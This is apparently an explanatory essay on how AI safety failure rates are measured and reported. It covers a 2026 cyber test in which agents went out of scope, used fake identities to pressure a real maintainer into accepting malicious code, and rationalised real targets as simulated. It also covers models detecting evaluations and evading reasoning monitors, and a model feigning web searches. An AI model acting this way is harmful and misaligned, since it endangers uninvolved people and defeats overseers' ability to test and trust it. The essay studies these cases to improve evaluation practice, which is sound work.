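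The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, while Challenging Prompts got seven right, about as many as would be expected from random guessing.

Many rates hardly changed between models, however, and the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. One badly wrong forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product.

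Outsiders can do something similar with public data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024, and its predictions were within roughly a factor of three on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents' work than for the rest. Public data is therefore least useful for the kind of system in the blackmail and sabotage tests.

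None of these methods can measure very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The invented blackmail situation, which arises once in ten million uses, would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million conversations.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A prompt that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a small chance of doing so. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that chance by sampling many answers to the same prompt or by using the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. They then look at how the highest chance among a set of prompts grows as the set gets larger.

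Let Q(n) be the chance that the most dangerous prompt one would expect among n causes a failure. They find that −log Q(n) tends to follow a power law, so every tenfold increase in n shrinks it by the same proportion. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts causes a failure once in 10⁶ tries and the worst of 1,000 once in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by a third again gives 2.67, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should cause a failure about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A model that looked safe on 1,000 prompts could therefore be fairly easy to break for someone with 100,000.

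Jones and colleagues used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are rough, but they are more useful than a report that only says no failures occurred. The method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same population. A forecast based on jailbreak attempts therefore estimates the effect of more such attempts, but it can't show how often ordinary users make them.

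*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another method, importance sampling, which involves making an unsafe version of a model that gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the difference. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each of those answers is 10,000 times less likely from the original model. The original's rate is then 10% divided by 10,000, or one in 100,000. A thousand samples from the unsafe version would contain about 100 harmful answers, while finding as many from the original would take ten million samples.

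Methods for generating realistic examples of rare behaviours are still at an early stage. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for these methods, found that no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of collecting real examples by repeated sampling and training a model to imitate them.

### Why incident counts are not rates

Incident records seem to offer evidence about real use that tests lack. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for real cases of scheming because behaviours seen in evaluations may not occur in real use. According to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), the study, by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, documented nearly 700 cases of AI systems ignoring instructions, evading safeguards or deceiving people.

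Common Dreams reported that chatbots were scheming against users "nearly five times as often as they did in October". The study had gathered its cases from users' posts on X, so the increase in posts doesn't establish that scheming became more frequent per use. That rate would have stayed the same if people had also used agents five times as much, and it might even have fallen if they had also become more willing to post about failures.

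Databases built from news reports have the same problem. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny, and that journalists cover only some of what happens. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) says, "Counts track who publishes," and adds that people seldom report controls that worked. Nobody files a report when an agent reads about an executive's affair and keeps sorting the mail, but such cases make up nearly all of the denominator in an incident rate.

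Even with good records, calculating a rate requires choosing a denominator. An essay in Tech Policy Press considers dividing harms in health care by the number of patient encounters in which an AI system was active. That number is fairly easy to estimate, but it counts encounters in which the AI did something trivial alongside those in which it drove the diagnosis. Finding out whether AI caused the harm would also require a comparison with care that didn't use it.

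*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. Its model divides incident counts by a rough measure of how many people are exposed to each kind of system, corrects for reporting delays and uses Google search trends to separate real changes from bursts of public attention. The resulting rates are approximate, but they show trends better than raw counts do. Raw records are still important because a verified harmful incident shows that the harm can happen in real life, and therefore that none of the factors in the chain is zero.

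### Acting before the base rate is known

For very severe harms, waiting to measure every factor before acting may be a mistake. Jones and colleagues point out that with high-stakes risks "even a single failure can be catastrophic". A developer that finds a way to get weapons instructions out of its model has good reason to block it without first estimating how many users would try it. OpenAI can measure ordinary failures in its own traffic, but still considers adversarial tests necessary for rare and severe ones.

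Past traffic is also a poor guide to what attackers will do. The triggering situation in the blackmail scenario would arise by accident, whereas people who want forbidden help will seek out a jailbreak once it becomes public. A situation that never occurred last month may then occur thousands of times this month.

How much the base rate matters depends on the cost of preventing the failure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a failure would do $10 billion of damage and that its yearly probability is between one in 100,000 and one in 100. The expected loss is then between $100,000 and $100 million a year. A fix that costs $50,000 a year is worthwhile even at the lowest probability, so nobody needs a better estimate before making it. Keeping the product off the market at a cost of $20 million a year is worthwhile only if the probability is above one in 500, which a single demonstrated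 failure can't establish.

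## Were the test conditions those of the product people use?

Failure rates from real traffic apply to a product with its usual filters, permissions and monitoring, but testers often change all three. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI agents in a configuration that was not for sale, and some of the agents targeted real people who had nothing to do with the test.

### The July 2026 incident

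AISI measured how well seven models could hack into two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice. Each agent had to solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and AISI ran the exercise 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, although some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances.

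Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so their number depends largely on how AISI divided up that episode. It is better to count the runs in which a model went out of scope. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44 combined runs. Those five averaged fewer than nine runs each, which is too few to show that any of them is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

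The 43 runs behind the 21% figure were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it left behind. If the runs had been independent, the 95% interval would be 11% to 35%. The real uncertainty is larger, and the figure may not apply to an agent working alone.

### What the conditions contributed

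AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block hacking. In a number of runs, AISI misconfigured the prompt, and as a result the agent wrongly believed it could solve the challenge only by going out of scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people) or to stay off the open internet.

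Open access let the agents reach real people, and the filters that might have stopped them were missing. The faulty prompts gave some agents a reason to look for another route, but they can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI ran the agents without filters throughout, so we can't tell from the incident how much the filters would have blocked.

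The companies and AISI describe the rules differently. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, OpenAI said its model's two actions used the internet in ways the test prompt prohibited. Both accounts could be true if the prompt excluded some uses of the internet but didn't mention contacting strangers. Mythos 5 did refer to an "out-of-scope list" when AISI later questioned it about the task.

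AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence of what an explicit prohibition would have done. The researchers reconstructed the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their earlier work into a summary. The researchers edited Mythos 5's summary and let the model continue in a simulation that could not reach the internet.

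The researchers first added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs, counting runs in which it only made preparations. But when the researchers stopped and asked the model about the same situation, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

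An explicit prohibition would therefore probably have prevented much of what happened in July, though not reliably. Accurate information about the target did not change the model's conduct in these runs. A question-and-answer test of Mythos 5's moral judgment would not have revealed the problem, because the model's answers were much better than its actions.

### Two readings of the same incident

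"You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again*. Mitchell sees this as an old problem in machine learning: systems find shortcuts that achieve the stated goal but not what their designers intended. She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the decisions of the people who gave capable agents the tools and access to do damage. Willison also found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing filters.

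Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming, emphasised that agents repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful. Models from several developers have behaved similarly, which suggests to him that the problem isn't specific to one company's training. He said that developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this behaviour and still can't, and that the science is too immature to show whether it is inevitable.

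Mitchell and Hobbhahn can both be right. Mitchell explains how the incident became possible, and AISI agrees that its own design choices partly enabled it. Hobbhahn describes what the models did with the opportunity. AISI had asked them to attack a simulated network, but nobody had asked them to deceive a stranger. The October experiments partly support both views. An explicit order stopped most of the attacks, as one would expect if the instructions were a large part of the problem. But the problem also lies in the model if it still needs that order after 16 reminders that its target is a real person.

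Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against grouping this incident with others from the same summer. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. He thought their common failure was that nobody was watching. AISI noticed the attack only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual outgoing traffic.

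### The caveats and the headlines

AISI warned that it had seen "a small number of events under very specific conditions" and couldn't say how likely the behaviour was under other conditions. It was unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. It did claim that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", which is a claim about whether the behaviour can occur and how severe it was.

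Many headlines left out the conditions. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, at least mentioned the test in the headline. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, used AISI's own cautious term in the headline but "went rogue" in the line below it. Scientific American also used "went rogue" in its headline, although Mitchell objects to the phrase in the article. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) was among the more careful reports, and reported the internet access, the disabled filters and AISI's uncertainty together.

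Small omissions changed the meaning. AISI had written that the risks appeared "without specific prompting". Pinsent Masons dropped "specific" in its headline, *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, though AISI had prompted the agents to hack something. The Record wrote that the agent had acted "all without human instruction", which is true of the fake identities but not of the task. AISI also added to the drama by describing the incident as the first time it had seen such risks "manifest this clearly" in the real world.

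In the full headline of Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026), the attack continues "even when tests flagged the risk to real people", which confuses the real attack with the follow-up simulations. The real attack took place in July. AISI ran the simulations afterwards, and the model continued in them despite the added warnings, but they put nobody at risk.

AISI said in August that it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently. In their follow-up, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR. METR does not appear to have published its review by early December 2026, so the detailed public analyses of the July transcripts come from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which built the model. The planned review is separate from METR's *Brief independent investigation of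 agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concerns the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and from Anthropic's agreement with METR, which covers incidents in Anthropic's own tests.

### Why testers switch safeguards off

When AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations, it again switched off the cyber classifiers. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) explains that this let AISI measure what the model attempts "with no interventions". A filter that blocks an action also hides the attempt from the testers. It is useful to know how the model behaves without the filter, because developers can replace it and attackers can find a way around it.

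The resulting number is the rate at which the model attempts something. To estimate how often an attempt would get through in the finished product, a reader also needs to know how often the safeguards would miss it:

rate in the product = P(attempt) × P(safeguards miss the attempt).

In a hypothetical case, a model attempts an unauthorised attack in 20% of runs. If the filters catch 95% of these attempts, an attack gets through in 1% of runs. If they catch half, one gets through in 10%. Either result applies only to the tested scenario.

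The safeguards would not necessarily catch nearly everything. Järviniemi and colleagues cite one of Anthropic's own incidents, in which Mythos 5's reasoning described its attack as a legitimate part of the exercise. Anthropic found that this description would probably have kept its offline monitor, which checks transcripts afterwards, from flagging the model.

AISI says that the models, as it configured them, aren't commercially available. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation, without the classifiers on Fable 5, its version for general release. AISI's test may therefore have been fairly close to the product an invited security firm uses, but it was much further from the one available to the public.

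A report should therefore state at least the following conditions. The middle column gives those of the July test.

| Condition | July 2026 test | What the reader can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and five others | Whether the result covers the model now in use |
| Safeguards | Cyber classifiers off | Whether the rate counts attempts or what gets past the filters |
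| Tools and permissions | Open internet; no instruction to avoid manipulating people | Whom the agent could reach, and what it had been told |
| Monitoring | General security monitoring, none built for the test | Whether anyone could have stopped a run in time |
| Access to this configuration | AISI, as a trusted testing partner | Who else could produce the same behaviour |

These conditions can change within one institution. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. In October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. A lower cyber score from AISI after that date could be partly due to the agent having fewer tools, so comparisons with its earlier scores should account for the change.

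An announcement can also give the configuration for only one side of a comparison. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. It is unclear from this wording whether GPT-6 Astra also ran without those safeguards. If it ran with them, they may account for some of the improvement.

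### Evaluation awareness

A test can also differ from real use because the model recognises that it is probably being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can bias a result in either direction. A model may behave better than it otherwise would when it suspects a test, which makes the measured failure rate too low. Anthropic suspected this of its blackmail experiments. The rate can also be too high, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people.

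Järviniemi and colleagues measured the two kinds of suspicion separately. They built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which the agent had already failed several times and could attack an outsider to make progress. Another model, Claude Opus 5, invented the results of the agent's actions. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and how often it stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated.

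| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | under 10% |

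Some of the low rates are weaker evidence of good conduct than others. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but its reasoning for holding back was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs, so its 8% rate might have been higher in a longer test.

The newer Claude models mostly gave better reasons, such as that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, but they also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that the exercise was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues hold that their data can't settle the question. That seems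 right, since the training and the awareness both changed between the same models.

GPT-6 Astra looked much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test (0% against 48%) but much worse in AISI's (32% against 7%). It may have behaved well in OpenAI's because it recognised the test as a check on its conduct, and attacked in AISI's because it recognised the internet there as fake. The two tests also used different scenarios, which might explain the reversal even if the model recognised neither test. AISI points out that GPT-6 Astra's attacks broke the rules of the task even if the targets were imaginary.

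Models' awareness that they are being tested has become much more of a problem since 2025. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, written that year, found that models noticed implausible details, such as a file that supposedly held an AI model but was far too small. Even so, in less than 1% of cases, a model's visible reasoning showed that it recognised the test and acted on that. This figure isn't directly comparable with AISI's, but the three OpenAI models in the table took the same test, and the rate at which they called the results fabricated rose from under 10% for GPT-5.5 to 24% and then 89% for the other two.

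The trend seems to have continued. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model can evade these monitors, counting how often its reasoning mentions a possible test is a less reliable measure of awareness.

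### How far a correction can be trusted

Evaluators can correct for a model recognising the test by discarding those runs, but they first have to identify them. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs while it was working. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The 2% figure leaves out any suspicion the model didn't write down, and the 45% figure may include cases where the question itself prompted the thought.

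Discarding runs also leaves less evidence. Opus 5.5 delivered no attacks in 300 runs, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on its attack rate. If it had suspected a test in 80% of those runs, only 60 would be left, and the limit would rise to 5%. If it had suspected a test in every run, the result would place no limit on its attack rate when it suspects nothing.

For GPT-6 Astra, the published totals allow almost any answer. In 89% of runs it said at some point that the results were fabricated, and in 32% it attacked. The totals don't show whether all, some or none of the other 11% of runs ended in an attack. At least about 64% of its attacks must have come in runs where it had called the results fabricated at some point. Reporting attack rates separately for runs with and without such statements would help, but the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, a model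 might mention fakery more often in long runs, which also give it more time to attack.

A model's stated belief that its target is simulated may also be an excuse. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave many bad reasons for thinking the person was simulated. One was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. Another was that the date was 2026, although Anthropic had released the model that June. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found, in any model, supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish the task, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

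If they are right, a correction that discounts attacks on "simulated" targets would excuse the failure that caused the July incident. Models also describe real work as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic. The researchers recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model calls its surroundings simulated. Good conduct deserves less credit when a model suspects a test, because a badly behaved model would also have a reason to behave well.

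AISI more cautiously left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the July incident because the model recognised the simulation too often for the results to be trustworthy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A September revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

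More realistic tests would reduce the need for corrections, and AISI is working on them, but realism can put outsiders at risk. The July agents had access to the real internet, so they could reach people outside the test. The simulations that replaced it are safe for outsiders, but GPT-6 Astra's output described their results as fabricated in nine runs out of ten.

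## What must a clinical trial report tell its readers?

Medical researchers, like AI testers, decide which results to count, which cases to leave out and what to publish. In a randomised trial, they assign people by chance to a treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo, then see how the groups fare. Since 1996 these trials have had a reporting standard called CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials). *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, a 30-item checklist and a diagram. It begins with a remark by the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done."

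The checklist covers what a report contains, not how good the trial is. The report of a badly designed trial can satisfy every item, but readers should then be able to see what is wrong with the trial.

### Committing to a question in advance

Researchers are supposed to enter a trial in a public, dated register such as ClinicalTrials.gov before the first participant joins. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors decided to consider only trials registered this way for publication. Without a register, someone who finds three favourable trials of a drug can't know whether seven others found no benefit and went unpublished.

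The registered plan names a primary outcome, the result that matters most for judging the treatment. Authors must state what they measured, when they measured it and how they summarised it. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives the example of the proportion of patients whose score on a depression scale has fallen by at least half after eight weeks. This detail stops researchers from measuring many things and presenting the best result as the one they were looking for. If they compare a useless drug with a placebo on 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

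Researchers may change the plan if they report the change and the reason. In one trial, the primary outcome was death from any cause, but fewer patients died than expected, so the trial was too small to answer the research question. The steering committee added a second primary outcome that also counted hospital admissions for heart and circulatory problems. The monitoring board had noticed the low death rate in a masked analysis, which hid the patients' treatments. If the committee had known which group was doing better, it could have picked an outcome that favoured the drug.

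### Outcome switching

Outcome switching means changing an outcome without declaring the change. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial published over six weeks in late 2015 in five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed CONSORT. It compared 67 trial reports with the plans that predated the trials, and counted any openly declared change as correct.

Even so, 58 of the 67 reports (87%) had discrepancies that broke the standard. The plans listed 97 primary outcomes. The reports presented 74 of them as primary outcomes, gave four a different status and left out 19. They also added 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new, an average of more than five per trial.

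Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 reports, and the journals published 23 of them. *JAMA* rejected every letter it received. So did the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

Goldacre and colleagues did not assess whether the switches changed any trial's conclusion. They cite an earlier review in which eight studies had examined how switching affected statistical significance, and found that it favoured significant results in half the trials. They added two outcomes to their own study after it ended, and declared both.

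### Counting everyone, and every harm

The template for the CONSORT (2025) flow diagram has boxes for the number of people the researchers assessed, turned away, assigned to each group, lost during the trial and analysed. Most of the boxes for losses have a space for the reasons. Suppose researchers assign 100 people to a drug and 100 to a placebo. Forty stop taking the drug because it makes them ill, and 45 of the other 60 recover. In the placebo group, five drop out and 50 of the other 95 recover. Among the people who finished, the recovery rates are 75% for the drug and 53% for the placebo. If none of the dropouts recovered, the rates among everyone assigned are 45% for the drug and 50% for the placebo. The diagram would show readers that the 75% figure leaves out 40 people.

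When an outcome either happens or doesn't, a trial report must give both the absolute and the relative effect. A drug that halves the risk of a stroke may cut it from 20% to 10%, or from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. AI papers need both figures too. Vaid pooled ten comparisons of agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat with agents that had not, and reported an odds ratio of 119. This does not mean that cheating was 119 times as common, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Rates of 7% and 94%, for instance, differ by a factor of about 13 but give an odds ratio of about 208.

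Reports must also list the harms in each group and explain how the researchers looked for them. Researchers who wait for patients to complain will probably record fewer side effects than those who question every patient at every visit. A report of "no serious side effects" may therefore mean that the researchers didn't ask about them. For an AI safeguard, the equivalent of a side effect is a harmless request that it blocks.

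Authors disclose who paid for the trial and what role the funder played, so readers don't mistake a company's study of its own product for an independent one. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a review of 75 methodological studies found that industry-funded studies reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as others. AI developers who test their own models have a similar interest in the results.

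### Whether the checklist has helped

A systematic review for Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, combined 50 evaluations of 16,604 trials. It found that journals that endorsed the CONSORT checklist published more complete reports on 25 of its 27 items than journals that didn't. Hopewell and colleagues caution that this can't prove the checklist caused the difference. Journals that endorsed it may already have had more careful editors.

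Trial reports still often omit information that readers need. In recent samples from particular fields, two thirds of reports lacked a complete definition of the outcomes. A review of 184 drug trials from 2015 and 2016 found that 28% gave no details of how the researchers had collected data on harms. Registration is also incomplete. In 2019, only 53 of 82 surgical journals required researchers to register a trial in advance.

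The COMPare results suggest that endorsing a standard achieves little unless someone checks reports against it. They also show the value of registration, because Goldacre and colleagues could identify switched outcomes only by comparing the reports with a dated plan.

### A flow diagram for a red-team study

A red-team report could include the same kind of diagram. In an invented example, testers want to know whether an AI agent that handles a company's expenses will hide its mistakes from the auditors. They draft 41 scenarios and run each ten times. In 30 scenarios the agent never hides a mistake, in ten it does so once, and in one it does so three times. The testers keep only that last scenario and rewrite it until the agent hides its mistake in most runs. Then they run the final wording 120 times.

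| Stage | Number | Losses and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios drafted | 41 | |
| Scenarios discarded | 40 | 30 with no failures in ten runs, 10 with one failure each |
| Scenarios tuned | 1 | 12 wordings tried, 11 discarded |
| Scenarios reported | 1 | |
| Runs started | 120 | |
| Runs excluded | 20 | 12 software crashes, 8 in which the agent identified the test |
| Runs scored | 100 | |
| Failures | 90 | |

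The headline failure rate would be 90%. The 40 discarded scenarios produced ten failures in 400 runs, or 2.5%, and the average over all 41 scenarios, weighted equally, is about 4.6%. A reader given only the 90% would get the impression that the agent usually didn't report its mistakes. With all three figures, the reader can see that the agent nearly always reported them across the drafted scenarios, and that the testers eventually found circumstances in which it usually didn't.

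Discarding scenarios limits what the 90% applies to but leaves it accurate, whereas excluding runs can make it wrong. The rate is 75% if the agent would have behaved well in all 20 excluded runs, and 92% if it would have misbehaved in all of them. Testers who choose their exclusion criteria after seeing the results can move the rate up or down as they like.

Medical researchers also turn people away, which limits the population their result applies to, but they do so before giving anyone the drug. The testers in the example selected a scenario by its results, which is like treating 41 patients and reporting only the one who got better. This is a normal way for a red team to find a fault, though it would be misconduct in a trial.

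### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

A trial estimates the average effect of a treatment in a defined population, whereas a red team looks for the worst case and uses each attempt to decide where to look next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this ability to adapt to a particular system as a key advantage over benchmarks. Testers who had to choose every scenario in advance would mostly find failures they had already thought of.

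Chouldechova and colleagues likewise exempt some red teaming from their requirements for measurement, because its purpose is to find examples of problems nobody had anticipated. The requirements of a clinical trial are appropriate when testers want to claim a rate, a cause or a difference between models.

Running a model is also far cheaper than treating a patient. The economist John Horton and others have questioned the value of preregistration, which means publicly committing to hypotheses and methods before collecting data, when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues for preregistration because low costs make it easy to try hundreds of versions and publish one. Vaccaro used 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices to test language models for anchoring, a bias in which a number seen beforehand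 pulls a later estimate towards it. Depending on the combination, the results showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect.

Vaccaro has the better argument. Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem either, because outsiders can repeat the version the researchers kept but still can't see the ones they dropped.

### Exploring first, then confirming

Testers can still try whatever they like if they separate exploration from confirmation. While exploring, they count their attempts. Then they register the behaviour they expect, the model version, the scoring rules, the number of runs and the grounds for excluding a run. They also set a procedure for producing new scenarios, run those scenarios as planned and report every result.

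The testers need to try new scenarios, because they chose and reworded the old one to produce failures. In the expenses example, suppose they suspect that the agent hides mistakes when it faces a deadline and can't reach a manager. A colleague who took no part in the exploration writes 30 new scenarios with both features and 30 matching ones without them, and the testers run each ten times. The agent hides a mistake in 72 of 300 runs with the features (24%) and in 6 of 300 without them (2%). The 24% is lower than 90%, but it applies to a kind of situation rather than to one carefully worded scenario.

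*A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) comes close to this design. Huang and colleagues had already done the exploratory work. In one of their scenarios, a model reads the log of an agent that requested data and never received it, then has to answer a question that depends on the data. In 200 reports, GPT-5.5 never flagged that it couldn't answer yet, even when instructed to be honest. Rocchia asked whether GPT-5.6 Sol would disclose the gap if it also had to fill in a structured record with a section for unresolved matters.

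Rocchia generated 114 new logs and accounted for all of them. Checks eliminated four of them, and a second model tried to write a "clean twin" for each of the other 110, a control version in which the data did arrive. This produced 103 usable pairs, and Rocchia took the first 100. The plan, code and cases were public before the first measured run.

Rocchia reported that the missing data was disclosed in 29 of 100 records with the extra section, compared with 5 of 100 simpler records without it. There were no false alarms for the matching logs that had no missing data. However, 71 of the 100 fuller records listed no unresolved issues.

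A second planned test measured whether the record improved the answer itself more than the honesty instruction did, and found no significant difference. Rocchia then checked the AI judge's marking by hand and agreed with it on only 11 of the 15 answers it had marked as flagging the problem, below the 80% agreement the plan required. Rocchia followed the rules fixed in advance and claimed neither an effect nor the absence of one.

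The study falls short of the ideal. Its new logs were all variations on one scenario, and the second test reused the logs from the first. Rocchia did the human marking alone. Rocchia had also written the software that the record format came from, which the paper declares as a conflict of interest.

Researchers can also hold back part of their data for confirmation. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models report about themselves, settled its claims after working on one part of the data and before scoring the rest. It also stated in advance what it would print if a claim failed, and one of its predictions held only in part.

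Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose confirming a result on a new model instead. Researchers register the experiment and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so nobody can have tuned the experiment to that model. They tested this on tasks with no real effect to find, such as detecting AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020. Six of the seven combinations of prompts and settings that had produced a false effect on the previous model did not produce one on the new model. The method suits claims about language models in general, but it is a poor check on a fault in one particular model, because the developer may have fixed a real fault before releasing the next model.

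Researchers could still try out prompts and models privately and register only the version that worked, so Vaccaro wants them to disclose how many they tried beforehand. They could lie, but making a false statement on the public record is riskier than leaving the number out.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) calls study registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety research. Gringras registered a study with 60,112 scored responses, then realised that one set of questions, meant to test whether models tell users what they want to hear, tested factual recall. Gringras added a suitable set, declared the change and kept the original questions as a comparison.

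*IatroBench* (2026), a registered test of whether models leave important information out of medical answers, departed further from its plan. The plan was to give every response in the main run a structured score and to leave out pilot data. Instead, the paper scored 245 of the 3,600 responses this way, and 540 of the 785 scores it used came from a pilot. It lists these departures in a table, so readers can see that the structured scores mostly describe the pilot.

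## What do crash-test ratings tell their readers?

A crash test is at least as contrived as the blackmail scenario. Engineers choose the speed and the barrier, and set the gap between a dummy's knees to within five millimetres. Buyers can still use the result because every car goes through the same published procedure and researchers have compared the ratings with deaths and injuries on the road.

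### Three programmes

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs the New Car Assessment Program. In its frontal test, a car hits a fixed barrier at 35 mph. A dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat, with one the size of a small woman beside it. Instruments measure the forces on each dummy, and engineers convert these into the chance of an injury serious enough to need hospital treatment. A chance below 10% earns five stars, and a chance above 40% earns one star.

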